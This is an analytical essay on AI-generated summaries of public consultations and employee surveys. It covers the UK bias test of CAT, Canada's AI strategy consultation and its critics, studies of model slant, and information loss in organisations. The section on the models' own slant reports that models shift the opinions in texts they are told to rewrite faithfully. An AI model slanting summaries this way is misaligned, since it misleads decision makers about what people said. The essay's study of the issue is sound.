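The Department for Transport's evaluation of its tool, CAT, had a more reassuring result. About 1,200 people recruited through the online platform Prolific answered three questions and gave their demographic details. Other online workers read the answers and decided which themes each contained. The department then had CAT assign themes from the same list, without giving it any information about the writers, and calculated an F1 score for each of the 3,612 answers.

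The department used regression, a statistical method that estimates the effect of each characteristic while holding the others constant, to see whether accuracy depended on age, disability, education, ethnicity, gender or first language. Together, these characteristics explained about 0.1% of the variation in accuracy. Answers by Asian respondents and by people of mixed ethnicity scored about 0.03 higher than answers by white respondents. The difference was statistically significant, but it did not appear consistently when the department analysed each question separately or used precision and recall instead of F1.

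Language is the characteristic most likely to matter here, because CAT receives only the text. People whose main language was not English scored 0.01 lower, with a standard error of 0.02, so the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.05 lower to 0.03 higher. That range excludes a very large loss, but a loss of 0.05 would concern a department that consults many people who write English as a second language.

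The department acknowledges that its test has limits. Working through Prolific requires reasonable English and some computer skills, so the people who find it hardest to write a response were probably not in the data. Only seven respondents had no formal qualifications and only 11 were aged 70 or over, which was too few to analyse either group. The workers who assigned the themes did not know who had written the answers, but they could have guessed from the language. If they and CAT misread the same dialect in the same way, the test would count their shared error as agreement.

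The test also covered only theme mapping. People had written the codebook, so the test could not show whether CAT is more likely to overlook a theme when the people who raise it write in an unusual way. Bias in identifying themes could do more harm than bias in mapping.

### How both results can hold

The two tests seem to contradict each other, but they measured different things:

| | Experiment with profiles | CAT's bias test |
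|---|---|---|
| What the software produced | Written summaries | Themes chosen from a fixed list |
| Information about the writer | Attached to the comment | Withheld |
| What differed between cases | The profile, while the text stayed the same | The writers, and therefore their texts |
| What the researchers measured | Changes in meaning, emphasis and framing | Agreement with themes that people had assigned |

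A model that chooses from a list has far less room to treat people differently than one that writes freely. A model that does both can tick "loss of pay" for a man and a woman alike, then write that he "argues" and she "worries". Its ticks would match a human analyst's perfectly, but its prose would still be biased. CAT also couldn't react to people's profiles, because it never received them. Withholding profiles is sensible and has no downside, but it doesn't work for the many people who identify themselves in their comments.

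The way CAT's evaluators averaged their results could also conceal some bias. The Department for Transport cites a 2025 study by Ashwin and colleagues, who found that language models' errors in sorting interviews varied systematically with who was being interviewed, though which groups fared worse depended on the model and the theme. Suppose a tool finds 90% of the night staff's comments about pay but 70% of their comments about safety, and that for day staff the figures are reversed. If both groups raise the two themes equally often, the tool's average accuracy is the same for both, even though a summary based on its output would understate the night staff's concern about safety.

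To test whether writing style affects what a summary includes, researchers could write one argument, such as the maintenance workers' point about faults, in several ways: as a formal memo, as a few hurried lines, and in the English of someone still learning the language. They could then add each version to the same set of responses and count how often the point appears in the summary. They should also give the same set to human analysts. Members of the public who took part in the department's research in 2023 worried that AI might be less accurate on poorly written responses, and added that people might be too.

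## How framing choices come to look like findings

A tool could treat every respondent alike and still produce a slanted summary, because it follows instructions that somebody wrote. Those instructions contain framing choices, which are decisions about wording, categories, order or emphasis that affect what the responses seem to mean. Suppose again that 150 of the 600 employees who favour the merged shift would accept it only if it ended by six o'clock. Support for the merger is 60% if the head of human resources tells the tool to count them as supporters, and 45% if she tells it to count them separately. An auditor who checked all 1,000 classifications against her instructions would find no mistakes in either case.

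The board may then read that "most employees support the merger", with no mention of the definition behind the claim. The head of human resources has laundered a framing choice, that is, presented its result as though the respondents had produced it. Someone makes the choice, the tool applies it to every response in the same way, and the report then attributes the result to the respondents, often with a phrase like "employees felt".

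None of this requires intent to deceive. She may have copied the definition from last year's survey without thinking about conditional answers, and the colleague who writes the report may not know there was a definition. Human analysts make the same choices, but a team of five would probably notice that two of them were counting conditional answers differently, and would have to discuss it. When a model applies one definition 1,000 times, nobody has a reason to discuss the definition.

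### The choices a commissioner controls

An honest analyst at the firm could defend either option in each row of this table.

| Choice | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| Heading | "Support for the merger" | "Issues to settle before a merger" |
| Background given to the model | A single shift would give many employees more time at home | A single shift would end the overlap between crews |
| Conditional supporters | Count them as supporters | Count them separately |
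| The 110 who take no side | Leave them out of the percentages | Keep them in |
| Merging of themes | Combine pay and machine faults as "operational concerns" | Keep them apart |
| Quantity words | "Some" | Numbers |
| Order | Most common reason first | Most serious risk first |

The choices under option A could produce this summary: "Two thirds of the employees who took a side support the merger, mainly because they want more time with their families. Some raised operational concerns, and others would welcome more information."

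The framing choices under option B could produce this summary: "Maintenance workers warn that machine faults may go unreported if the crews no longer overlap. A quarter of employees expect to lose pay, and 110 say they need more information. Fewer than half (45%) support the merger without conditions."

Both summaries are accurate. The board would probably approve the merger and send out a leaflet after reading the first, but after reading the second it would probably wait until somebody had looked into the faults and the pay. It normally sees only one summary, so it has no way of knowing how much its decision depended on the framing choices.

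Merging themes is the least visible of these choices. Aleksei Turobov and Diane Coyle analysed 63 United Nations texts in four ways and found no technical ground for choosing one method over the others. Each method they automated produced a different set of themes. According to Leam, a customised version of GPT-4 attached 713 labels to passages, and the researchers grouped these into 12 themes. A script that sent each document to the model separately returned 473 labels and 57 overlapping themes, and two further rounds of merging reduced the themes to nine. A statistical model based on which words tend to occur together produced 14 rough topics. Turobov and Coyle wrote the script's merging rules themselves, and they argue that whoever writes such rules decides which themes exist.

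Their results also suggest a limit to this power. All four methods, including a manual analysis by five experts, covered the same core subjects, such as human rights, security and international cooperation. Merging rules probably matter most for the less common subjects. A more direct test would be to give two teams the same 57 themes and different merging rules, then compare which themes remained.

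### Canada's consultation on AI

In October 2025, Canada's industry ministry, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), spent 31 days collecting the public's ideas for a new national AI strategy. The AI minister, Evan Solomon, also appointed a task force of 28 experts, who wrote 32 reports. In the online consultation, more than 11,300 people and organisations gave about 64,600 responses to 26 questions. ISED published the results in February in *Engagements on Canada's Next AI Strategy* (2026).

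The ministry analysed the responses with a commercial survey tool and its own system, which used four language models, one each from Cohere, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The system cleaned the responses and sorted them into themes and subthemes. Staff reviewed its work at several stages, and some of the report's text came directly from its output. The ministry described the result as "thorough, unbiased reporting in record time".

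The report gives percentages for the respondents' ages, sectors and provinces, but describes their opinions only with expressions such as "many", "widespread" and "general consensus". The technology news site BetaKit pointed out in *Ottawa releases findings from AI task force and public consultation* that readers could not tell who held a given view or how many people did. The ministry had classified the responses by question, subject and sentiment, so it could have printed at least some counts.

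The ministry published one figure about the analysis, a success rate of at least 90% in categorising responses, but did not say what counted as success. If the rate is for individual responses, up to 6,460 of them could be in the wrong category. Even a rate of 100% would not show that the summary was fair, just as the firm's tool could report either 60% or 45% without making a mistake.

The ministry also described a "general consensus among participants" about what public trust depends on. But participants answered fewer than six of the 26 questions on average, so about 2,500 of them, or 22%, answered a typical question. Any consensus can only be among the people who chose to write about trust.

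Several of the findings closely resemble the questions:

| What the ministry asked | What it reported |
|---|---|
| What efforts would "attract, develop and retain top AI talent" | Respondents "strongly emphasized the need" to "attract, retain and develop top AI talent" |
| Which gaps in "compute, data, connectivity" hold back innovation | Canada has gaps in "high-performance compute, data accessibility, and connectivity" |
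| How companies can grow "while retaining ownership, IP and economic sovereignty" | Respondents want measures "to ensure Canadian ownership of intellectual property (IP) and data" |

A person who answers a question about how to keep AI researchers in Canada has not necessarily stressed the need to keep them, though many respondents probably do want them to stay. Similarly, an employee who suggests a finishing time for the merged shift has not necessarily asked for the merger. BetaKit noticed that the findings echoed what Solomon and the prime minister, Mark Carney, had advocated before the consultation. Respondents may have agreed with them, but the wording of the questions could also explain the similarity.

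The report's warnings about an AI bubble, job losses and environmental damage are better evidence of what respondents thought, because none of the 26 questions mentions these subjects. But all eight sections on the online consultation put needs and proposals before the warnings. The sections follow the ministry's questionnaire, yet the ministry's web page for the consultation, *Engagements on Canada's next AI strategy*, numbers them from one to eight under the title "Key themes". A reader could easily mistake this for a public ranking, with talent first and safety fifth.

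### Disagreement among the experts

In *An Illusion of Consensus*, the law professor Michael Geist argued that the ministry had softened the experts' advice and smoothed away their disagreements. He gave all 32 task force reports to ChatGPT and Perplexity and asked for the main themes and areas of disagreement. On regulation, for example, some experts wanted to move quickly, while others feared that broad rules would slow adoption and hurt Canadian firms. He wrote that trust had become a settled objective in the ministry's summary.

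Geist compared the ministry's AI summary with one he had generated using a different request. The ministry's stated aim was to identify common themes, while Geist also asked for disagreements, which a model will usually find if asked. His comparison therefore shows how much a request can affect a summary, but not which summary was closer to the reports.

People who read the reports themselves largely support him. The reporter Josh Scott read all 348 pages for BetaKit's *We read every submission from Canada’s AI task force*. He found that the experts mostly agreed about Canada's problems, such as its struggle to turn research into products, but proposed widely varying and sometimes conflicting solutions. Daniel Debow, who chairs the advocacy group Build Canada, wanted "clear and lightweight" rules and no revival of the AI bill that had lapsed in parliament. Mary Wells, an engineering dean,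 wanted "red lines" that would ban some uses of AI and an independent body to monitor the government's own use. Jaxson Khan, a former adviser at the ministry, also read all 32 reports and concluded that the diagnosis was consistent but "the prescriptions are not", according to BetaKit's *An insider’s take on Canada’s AI task force report*.

The ministry's summary of the same reports describes "widespread support" for ethical safeguards and "streamlined regulatory frameworks" with several tiers of risk. Debow could accept "streamlined" and Wells could accept the tiers, so a minister who read only this sentence would not know he had to choose between their positions.

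The ministry's summary also weakened advice about public money. James Neufeld, who runs a technology company, wrote that grants often tie up talent in "zombie" companies, and Sonia Sennik of the start-up programme Creative Destruction Lab wanted "procurement over grants". The summary recommends better procurement, but it lists grants among the investments that experts favoured and omits the objection to them. It does list outdated computer systems and risk-averse purchasing among the obstacles, so Geist goes a little too far when he suggests that it spares the government any blame.

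### Strict regulation and the "general consensus"

In *Canada's AI Strategy Consultation*, legal scholar Teresa Scassa compares the body of the ministry's report with its conclusion. According to the body, many respondents were sceptical of generative AI and demanded "strict regulation, penalties for non-compliance" and rules that uphold Canadian values. The conclusion instead describes a "general consensus" that people will trust AI only if it is open, accountable and well governed. It lists certification, independent audits and public education about AI as the ways to achieve this. Scassa argues that without a legal framework these tools amount to little more than self-regulation. She calls the consensus convenient for a government that was probably heading in that direction already.

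Her evidence is in the ministry's own text and doesn't depend on any AI tool, but she overstates it slightly. She writes that the concluding section mentions only clarity and streamlining on regulation. That section also includes "strict liability laws" to protect critical assets, and the report's introduction lists "risk-based regulation" as a key theme. The penalties for non-compliance do disappear, however.

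Asking a model to find common themes can produce a summary that is accurate but misleading, and it tends to favour the respondents who asked for least. Suppose half the respondents want binding rules with penalties and the other half want voluntary standards. Both halves might accept independent audits, so a model asked for common themes will accurately report that support. The reader will not learn that half the respondents thought audits were far from enough.

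Knowing whether this happened in Canada would require counting the respondents who wanted strict regulation, which Scassa did not do. She does show that the ministry's emphasis changed from one page to another, which is a serious fault in a summary whichever emphasis was right.

### BetaKit's recount

The ministry acknowledged one division, between "optimism for AI's potential and skepticism about its risks". The Pixel Envy post *Engagements on Canada’s Next A.I. Strategy* objected that this wording makes the two sides seem to have similar weight without giving evidence that they do.

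For BetaKit's *We ran the numbers on Canada’s AI consultation*, journalists tried to supply the missing numbers by listing keywords and using a program to search the published responses for them. Words about economic benefits appeared in 35.6% of entries and words about harms in 34.6%. Among the narrower themes, economic growth appeared in 35%, ethical harms in 32%, environmental harms in 27% and productivity in 21%.

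These figures measure vocabulary. BetaKit counted "privacy" as a possible sign of concern about harm, but a respondent who thinks privacy law is holding back Canadian companies uses the word too. Respondents also tend to repeat the words of a question. At least seven of BetaKit's ten most common word families, including "ethics", "investment" and "talent", occur in the ministry's questions. One question asks about the "business enabling environment", so the word "environment" in an answer may not refer to nature.

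BetaKit's headline calls the public divided, but the percentages are not evidence of that. A response can contain both kinds of words, so the two groups could be completely separate or almost identical. Someone who wants economic growth and worries about data centres would count towards both percentages without being on either side.

The journalists also took their four themes from the ministry's summary, so they could correct the weight given to each theme but would not discover one that the ministry had left out. None of the four was regulation, so their count does not test Scassa's claim. The count is still useful evidence that talk of harm was about as common as talk of benefits, which nobody could have learned from the ministry's report.

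Polls are better evidence of what Canadians in general think. The radio station CJME reported on two from 2025. In one, by Leger, 85% of respondents thought that governments should regulate AI tools to ensure ethical and safe use. In the other, by North Poll Strategies, 60% preferred a government that is sceptical of AI and tries to protect people from harm. Few people would defend unethical and unsafe use, so the wording of the first question probably raised agreement somewhat. The second question offers a clearer choice, and its result suggests that the public is more cautious than an even split would imply.

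### The people who refused to take part

More than 160 organisations and experts signed an open letter against the consultation while it was running, according to ICLMG's *Civil Society Launches People's Consultation on AI*. They refused to answer the survey and wanted more time, a more representative task force and a new questionnaire. The letter, BCCLA's *Civil Society and Human Rights Groups Reject "National Sprint" on AI Strategy*, criticises the survey's "leading language, predetermined framing" and the priority it gives to business interests.

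The questions largely support the complaint about framing. One asks what would make Canada's AI companies "own the podium", and none asks whether the country should speed up the adoption of AI. Sceptics still responded, and the ministry itself reported that "skepticism runs deep". The boycott may have weakened criticism in the results more than the wording did. If the signatories stayed away as they promised, their arguments are missing from the responses, and even a perfect summary would understate the opposition.

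Future of Good's *People’s Consultation on AI launched as antidote to Canada’s 30-day rapid sprint* (2026) reports that some critics of the government's consultation organised a rival one, the People's Consultation on AI, to escape what they called "industry-dominated frames". The organisers announced it under a headline that called for government regulation, so it had a frame of its own. It attracted 65 submissions, which went to the prime minister and two other ministers on 30 March, according to Future of Good's *People’s Consultation on AI attracts 65 submissions to feds* (2026). More than 65 people took part, because some submissions came out of group discussions, but most participants were people whom the first consultation had annoyed. The submissions are useful for finding reasons and specific proposals, such as the Canadian Muslim Lawyers Association's call for mandatory human rights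 assessments of public-sector AI, but they are no better than the ministry's responses for estimating what Canadians think.

### The ministry's reply

In December 2025, before the results came out, Solomon said that the analysis complied with the Treasury Board's rules and that the ministry would publish the comments (Karadeglija, 2025, *Ottawa using AI to review public comments on its national AI strategy*). The ministry did publish them, along with the experts' reports. When BetaKit later asked how the system had weighted the responses, a spokesperson pointed to the summary and the data file but did not answer.

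The phrase "general consensus" is a claim about how many people agree, so it is hard to excuse on the grounds that the report was only a rough summary. That defence is better than the one the spokesperson gave, and it reasonably excuses leaving out many details. Carole Piovesan, a lawyer who took part in an earlier federal consultation, told BetaKit that such documents are meant to give "a flavour" of the discussion, and the ministry warned in its conclusion that it was not offering a detailed view of the responses.

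Scassa rightly credits the ministry for its openness. BetaKit's count depended on the published data, and Geist's comparison depended on the experts' reports. Publication is one of the main safeguards against laundering, but here the ministry published only the material, not its method. The political scientist Blair Attard-Frost, in *Canada’s new AI strategy is off to a bad start*, points out that the ministry did not disclose its prompts, its criteria for classifying responses or its procedure for human review. Outsiders can reanalyse the responses, but they can't repeat what the ministry did or find the step at which "strict regulation" dropped out. The cause may have been a prompt, a model or an official working to a tight word limit.

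Scassa also notes that people slant summaries even without AI, but she thinks a technical system makes the result seem objective and scientifically rigorous. Citing four models and a 90% success rate makes a summary sound like a measurement, so readers are less likely to ask who chose the headings.

The last step came in June 2026, when the government published ISED's *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*. The strategy cites the more than 11,000 submissions and calls the government's plan "exactly the pragmatic and prudent approach Canadians told us they wanted". The consultation report had said that respondents urged a "cautious, sovereignty-focused approach", but the report's conclusion, which also covers the experts, changed this to "a balanced approach". "Prudent" is a fair synonym for "cautious", but "pragmatic" seems to be the government's own word. The strategy also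 calls the respondents "Canadians", although they were volunteers and 35% of those who named their sector worked in technology.

### The model's own slant

A language model can add its own slant to a summary even if the commissioner's instructions are neutral. The commissioner can fix a bad instruction by rewriting it, but may have to replace a slanted model.

Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, asked nine models to turn people's arguments into social media posts or to improve posts that people had written. The texts covered 13 contested topics, and the researchers told the models to preserve each writer's voice and meaning. Software scored how strongly each text supported or opposed its topic, before and after the change. The models tended to shift the opinions in the texts in consistent directions, such as for gun control and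 against atheism.

Not all of this slant looks political. Google's Gemma 3 made one set of posts more favourable to every topic except atheism, and the topics included both Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump. A general tendency towards positive wording could explain that. In a consultation summary, the same tendency might soften criticism of any proposal, whichever party made it.

The slants were also very similar across models from different companies. If this also holds for summaries, Canada's use of four models offered less protection than it seems to, because all four could agree simply because they share the same slant.

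In a second experiment, Tsirtsis and colleagues separated a model's own slant from the slant added by its instructions. The social network X has a button that asks the Grok model to explain a post. The researchers ran this feature on 39 posts in favour of abortion rights and 39 against, and collected 1,170 statements from Grok. When a post favoured abortion rights, 35% of the statements supported its position. When a post opposed them, more than half did. The researchers then removed X's four guidelines to the model one at a time. One guideline was to challenge "mainstream narratives", and without it the difference was no longer statistically significant. After statistical adjustment, that guideline accounted for about 20 percentage points of the 24-point gap in support between the two kinds of post, so most of the slant came from X's instruction rather than from the model.

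Both experiments dealt with single posts, so they don't show how large the effects are when a model summarises thousands of responses. A small shift in each response might add up or be lost among other errors.

In *When Neutral Summaries Are Not That Neutral*, Vijay, Priyanshu and KhudaBukhsh asked four models to write neutral, Democratic-aligned and Republican-aligned summaries of 20,344 news articles about American politics. A classifier was slightly worse at telling the neutral summaries from the Democratic ones than from the Republican ones. The difference averaged 2% to 4% depending on the topic, and the largest, on guns, was 9.5%. In one example, the neutral summary of an article about hoax calls to schools described an "urgent need for gun control".

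This is fairly weak evidence of a slant towards the Democrats. The test compared the summaries with one another and not with the articles, so some of the slant may have come from the articles. The models may also have exaggerated more when they imitated Republicans, which would make the neutral version look Democratic by comparison. All four models date from 2023, so the size of the effect has little bearing on the models that governments use now.

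A department could run the two comparisons on its own consultation. It would first give several models the same responses and instructions, then give one model several sets of instructions that officials consider equally fair. It would need to repeat each run a few times, since a model's wording varies between identical runs. If changing the instructions determines whether the firm's maintenance workers appear in the summary, whichever model is in use, the head of human resources should check her prompt before attributing the problem to the software.

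### Whether AI removes analysts' preconceptions

Some reviewers in the Scottish trial of Consult thought the tool protected against framing, because themes that come from AI are free of the preconceptions that analysts bring to the responses. This view has some merit. An official who has worked on a policy for two years knows which objections to expect and may file an unfamiliar one under the nearest familiar heading. A model has no such history with the policy and no career stake in it. Using a model also leaves a better record, because the department can keep the prompt and run it again, but it cannot repeat an analyst's first reading of the responses.

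The argument works best for preconceptions that affect how an analyst reads a particular response, and much less well for those that the department builds into the question, the background note and the merging rules. Such preconceptions could enter through both Consult's background notes and the Scottish officials' edits to its themes. If the firm's background note presents the merger as a way to give employees more time at home, the model applies the head of human resources' preconception to all 1,000 comments.

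## How information changes on its way up an organisation

Decision makers relied on other people's summaries long before software could write them. Suppose a maintenance worker at the invented firm tells his supervisor that a merged shift would leave machine faults unreported. The board will hear about it only if the supervisor, the plant manager and a director each pass it on. Researchers have studied such chains for decades, and their findings bear on AI summaries because a survey tool takes over some of those three people's work.

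### Conclusions without the evidence

Six mechanics might each tell their supervisor about a fault they learned of only because the outgoing crew mentioned it. The supervisor then tells the plant manager that "maintenance has reservations about the merged shift". In *Organizations*, first published in 1958, March and Simon (1993) call this uncertainty absorption, where someone draws a conclusion from evidence and passes on only the conclusion.

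The plant manager cannot tell how many people complained, or whether anyone described a real fault. If the supervisor suspected that two of the six were exaggerating, the plant manager won't know that either. He can only judge how far he trusts the supervisor.

Organisations could not work without uncertainty absorption, because a director who examined the evidence for every statement would have no time for other work. But if the conclusion is wrong or too vague, nobody further up has the evidence to correct it. A language model that turns 40 comments about machine faults into "some operational concerns" leaves the board, like the plant manager, without the details needed to reach a better conclusion.

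### Loss at each level

If the supervisor, the plant manager and the director each pass on 80% of what matters, 51% (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8) reaches the board. A single point, such as the handover of faults, therefore has a 51% chance of reaching it.

The economist Gordon Tullock called the problem "whispering down the lane". In a passage that Econlib's *Inside Leviathan* quotes, he wrote that error increases exponentially with the number of people in the chain and the complexity of the message. In the firm's case, though, the share of information that survives falls exponentially, while the total loss grows by less with each person: 20% after one, 36% after two and 49% after three.

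Another economist, Oliver Williamson, put the idea into a formula in 1967. *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability* (van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, 2015) sets out the formula and extends it. If a share *a* survives each step and the organisation has *n* levels, then *a*<sup>*n*−1</sup> survives all the steps. The number of levels depends on how many subordinates each manager has. A firm with 1,000 workers and ten subordinates per manager needs four levels, which means three steps.

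Williamson's *a* measures how fully subordinates carry out a superior's intentions, so the formula is about instructions passing down. But he argued in the same article that similar losses occur as information passes up. He added that when an organisation grows, its executive has to give up some detail about each part, because he was already fully occupied before it grew.

By this formula, removing a level of management would leave the board better informed. If each manager had about 32 subordinates, the firm would need only three levels, and 64% of what matters would reach the board. But those managers would have less time for each subordinate, and if each manager passed on less than about 72% of what matters, the board would be worse informed than before.

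All this assumes that nobody recovers what a lower level left out. Two other economists, Robin Marris and Dennis Mueller, thought that monitoring could correct errors along the way. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reply that a copy cannot be more faithful than its original. They are right about a chain with no other source of information, but a plant manager can walk over to the workshop and ask. Downs (1964), in *A Theory of Bureaucracy*, argued that large organisations need duplicate channels and ways to bypass the middle levels. These look inefficient, but they let the people at the top check how much the official channel distorts information.

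The arithmetic also covers only omissions, but people change what they pass on. The psychologist Frederic Bartlett had participants pass drawings and texts from one person to the next. After 18 people had each copied the previous person's drawing, an owl had become a recognisable cat. Opinions in the texts sometimes turned into their opposites, though participants often believed they had left out only inessential details.

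Colleagues who can ask each other questions should do better than this. But according to a more recent essay on the website Econlib, clarification takes more effort in a hierarchy, because the person with the question does not deal directly with the person who knows the answer. The essay's case for hierarchies is that they gather far more information than one person could, so a decision maker may end up better informed even after much of it is lost.

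### Reluctance to pass on bad news

Managers probably pass on some kinds of points more often than others. Suppose points reach the board through a chain of three managers, each of whom passes on 90% of neutral points and 50% of unwelcome ones. The board then hears about 73% of the neutral points and 13% of the unwelcome ones. Downs predicted something similar, that officials at the top of a tall hierarchy would get a picture that is too optimistic and too close to what they already believed.

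People hesitate to give bad news even when they have little to lose. In a 1970 experiment, the psychologists Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser asked participants to pass on a message telling a stranger to phone home about good or bad news. Participants were less likely to pass on the whole message when the news was bad. Rosen and Tesser named this the MUM effect, for keeping mum about undesirable messages. According to The Decision Lab's *The MUM Effect*, they designed the experiment to rule out other explanations, such as an existing relationship with the recipient or an obvious reward or punishment for the messenger.

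A later experiment with 309 people, *It's More Than Self-Presentation*, also found that people were most reluctant when the news was bad. It made no difference whether the recipient got in touch face to face, by text message or by email. The results were better explained by a private fear of upsetting the recipient than by a wish to look good.

Employees often have something to lose by passing on bad news. *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin, 2003) cites several studies in which subordinates played down negative information when reporting to superiors, including studies by William Read in 1962 and by Karlene Roberts and Charles O'Reilly in 1974. Subordinates appeared to do this most when they wanted promotion and did not trust their boss.

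These findings are less solid than their frequent citation suggests. Read judged accuracy by whether subordinates and their bosses agreed about the problems in the subordinate's job, but they could also disagree because the boss had not been listening. Milliken and colleagues call the evidence on ambition and trust inconsistent. The evidence supports the view that bad news is more likely to get lost than good news, but gives no dependable figure for how much more likely.

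### Employees who say nothing

Some complaints never reach a manager because nobody makes them. Milliken and colleagues interviewed 40 full-time employees about occasions when they had kept a concern to themselves. Thirty-four had at least once felt unable to tell a superior about something they thought was important. Fourteen mentioned problems with how the organisation worked or ideas for improving it, a category that would include the handover of faults. One man at a not-for-profit organisation said, "When there are holes in the research process, we generally don't say anything".

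The interviewees gave a variety of reasons, and many gave more than one:

| Reason for keeping quiet | People out of 40 | Would anonymity help? |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of a label such as "troublemaker" | 12 | Yes |
| Fear of damaging a relationship | 11 | Mostly |
| Belief that speaking up would change nothing | 10 | No |
| Fear of punishment | 9 | Yes |
| Unwillingness to harm or embarrass someone else | 8 | Not much |

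The top and bottom rows differ by only four people, so the order means little. The interviewees were volunteers from part-time business classes at one university, and they knew the study was about speaking up. Having kept quiet once in a job is also an easy criterion to meet. The study is better evidence of why people stay silent than of how many do.

Twenty-six of the 34 said that colleagues knew about the same problem and were also uncomfortable raising it. Many employees can therefore know about a problem that senior managers have never heard of. Morrison and Milliken, in *Sounds of Silence*, argue that senior managers may take such silence for agreement, and that employees may hold back criticism even when management asks for it. They also expect silence to be worse in organisations with many levels, where senior managers seldom meet junior staff. They cite an *Industry Week* survey of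 845 line managers, in which only 29% of first-level supervisors thought their organisation encouraged people to express opinions openly.

Later research by Morrison and two colleagues suggests that feeling powerless is a large part of why employees don't speak up. They ran a laboratory experiment and two surveys, including one of healthcare workers, according to NYU Stern's *Why Employees Often Don't Speak Up*.

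### The Challenger estimates

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart soon after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people on board. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the accident. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report, he wrote that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew ranged from roughly 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher risk estimates, and management gave the very low ones. At 1 in 100,000, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one. Over the whole programme, it lost two in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68.

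The gap in estimates did not follow rank exactly. For the main engines, engineers at NASA's Marshall centre put the chance of failure at 1 in 300, while the NASA managers they reported to put it at 1 in 100,000. But engineers at the manufacturer, Rocketdyne, put it at 1 in 10,000, which is closer to the managers' figure than to the Marshall engineers'.

Feynman thought NASA's managers might have exaggerated the shuttle's safety to keep their funding, or might have believed their own figure, which would show "an almost incredible lack of communication" with their engineers (quoted on the website Laboratorium, 2003). The hierarchy lost the information only in the second case. Feynman did not decide between the two, so his appendix shows how far apart views at the top and bottom of an organisation can be, but does not establish why.

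Feynman's appendix to the Challenger accident report also contains a clearer example of uncertainty absorption. On an earlier flight, hot gas had eroded one of the rubber rings that sealed the joints of the booster rockets, to a third of the ring's radius. In tests, a ring had to be cut three times as deep before it failed, so officials spoke of "a safety factor of three". Feynman objected that the rings were never supposed to erode at all. A new bridge has no safety factor if one of its beams cracks a third of the way through under normal load. Anyone who heard only the officials' phrase would have been reassured, and would not have known that the erosion behind it was a warning.

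As Downs had recommended, Feynman did not rely only on the official channel. He interviewed engineers as well as managers, so he could compare their figures.

### One filter in place of many

An AI summary of employees' comments could bypass the managers in a similar way. The model doesn't risk losing a promotion or upsetting a boss. If the summary has a 70% chance of including the point about the handover of faults, the board is better off with it than with the chain of managers, which has a 51% chance of passing the point on.

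But other managers might have passed on what these three left out. Suppose the same problem exists at four factories, each with its own three managers between the workshop and the board. If the four chains are independent, the point has a 94% chance of reaching the board through at least one of them. A single tool that reads the comments from all four factories still has only a 70% chance of including it, because a model that drops this sort of point at one factory will probably drop it at the others too. The models in DeliberationBank all covered unusual opinions less well, by similar amounts, so switching to another supplier might not help.

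The 94% figure is too high because managers at different factories work for the same board. If they all avoid telling it about problems with the plan it favours, four chains are hardly better than one. This shared reluctance is the best argument for using software.

A firm can also keep both channels. At a single factory, a tool with a 70% chance of delivering the point and a chain of managers with a 51% chance would together deliver it 85% of the time, if their errors were independent. The advantage disappears if the firm stops asking managers what they have heard, or if managers read the AI summary first and report only what agrees with it. CXM's *AI Handles Simple People Data Well* cites Gallup data suggesting that employers are removing middle managers and giving the remaining ones more subordinates, so some firms may lose the channel through managers without deciding to.

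CXM also reports on PYX-Voice, a 2026 benchmark that tested seven language models on 84 tasks involving employee feedback. The models scored between 76% and 82% on tasks with clear numerical answers, but between 14% and 57% on tasks that required a specific recommendation from scattered and ambiguous comments. Some models just repeated the comments, and others gave generic advice such as "improve communication", from which the firm's board would not be able to tell that the comments were about machine faults.

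Perceptyx, which backed the benchmark, sells employee surveys and has an interest in showing that general-purpose models need supervision. The models the benchmark covered, such as Claude Opus 4.8, are also no longer the newest. Even so, a recommendation is one step further from the evidence than a summary, so a board that asks for a recommendation has less chance of noticing a mistake.

### What employee-survey products do

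Software often adds a step to the chain of managers without replacing it. Culture Amp, a survey company, describes an imaginary administrator who receives survey results in the morning and whose senior leaders want a summary by the afternoon. She copies the AI summary into a message for her manager and adds it to a presentation. Her leaders receive a model's selection from the comments after she, and possibly her manager, have made further choices.

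Workday sells a similar product, Peakon. According to Workday's *AI Comment Summarization* (2025), Peakon automatically produces up to three summaries at the end of a survey round, one each for employees who gave low scores (0 to 6), middling scores (7 or 8) and high scores (9 or 10). Each has at most three paragraphs. Managers can also request a summary of any comments they select, such as the answers to one question. Workday's guidelines determine which themes get priority, so the vendor makes some of the framing choices.

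| | Workday Peakon | Culture Amp |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum for a summary | 10 comments | 5 "meaningful" comments |
| Automatic grouping | By the employee's score | By positive, negative or neutral sentiment |
| Comments not in English | Left out unless the customer turns on translation | Translated into English first |
| Who can read the summary | Managers with access to the comments | Administrators, and people they share it with |
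| Whether readers can see the comments | Yes | Only if administrators allow it |

Culture Amp lets an administrator share a summary while withholding the comments behind it. This makes uncertainty absorption a software setting, and a reader who doubts the summary cannot read any of the original comments. There can be good reasons to withhold comments, since they may name people or reveal who wrote them.

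Peakon gives its readers the comments but does not save past summaries, so a manager who wants to keep one has to copy it. If he deletes a sentence from the copy before sending it to the board, nobody can retrieve the original from the software to compare.

Smaller rules can also leave out or blur what employees said. Culture Amp counts a comment as meaningful only if it has more than two words and its software has given it a topic and a sentiment, so "Unsafe handover" would not count towards the minimum. The software also cannot summarise what people write in the "other" box of a multiple-choice question, where respondents give reasons the survey's designers did not think of. Its neutral group includes mixed comments, so a comment from an employee who would accept the merged shift if it ended by six o'clock could be summarised together with comments from colleagues who don't mind either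 way.

### Small groups and anonymity

Minimum comment counts can prevent small groups from getting a summary. Suppose the 40 maintenance workers belong to five crews of eight. If everyone in a crew wrote one comment, the crew's supervisor could not get a Peakon summary, which requires at least 10 comments. The crew could reach 10 only if some of them commented on more than one question or in more than one survey round. The head of maintenance could request a summary for the whole department if it wrote 10 or more comments, but Peakon might still not produce one automatically. For example, if 24 people wrote one comment each, and nine gave low scores, eight middling scores and seven high scores, no score group would have the 10 comments needed for an automatic summary. All three groups would meet Culture Amp's minimum of five.

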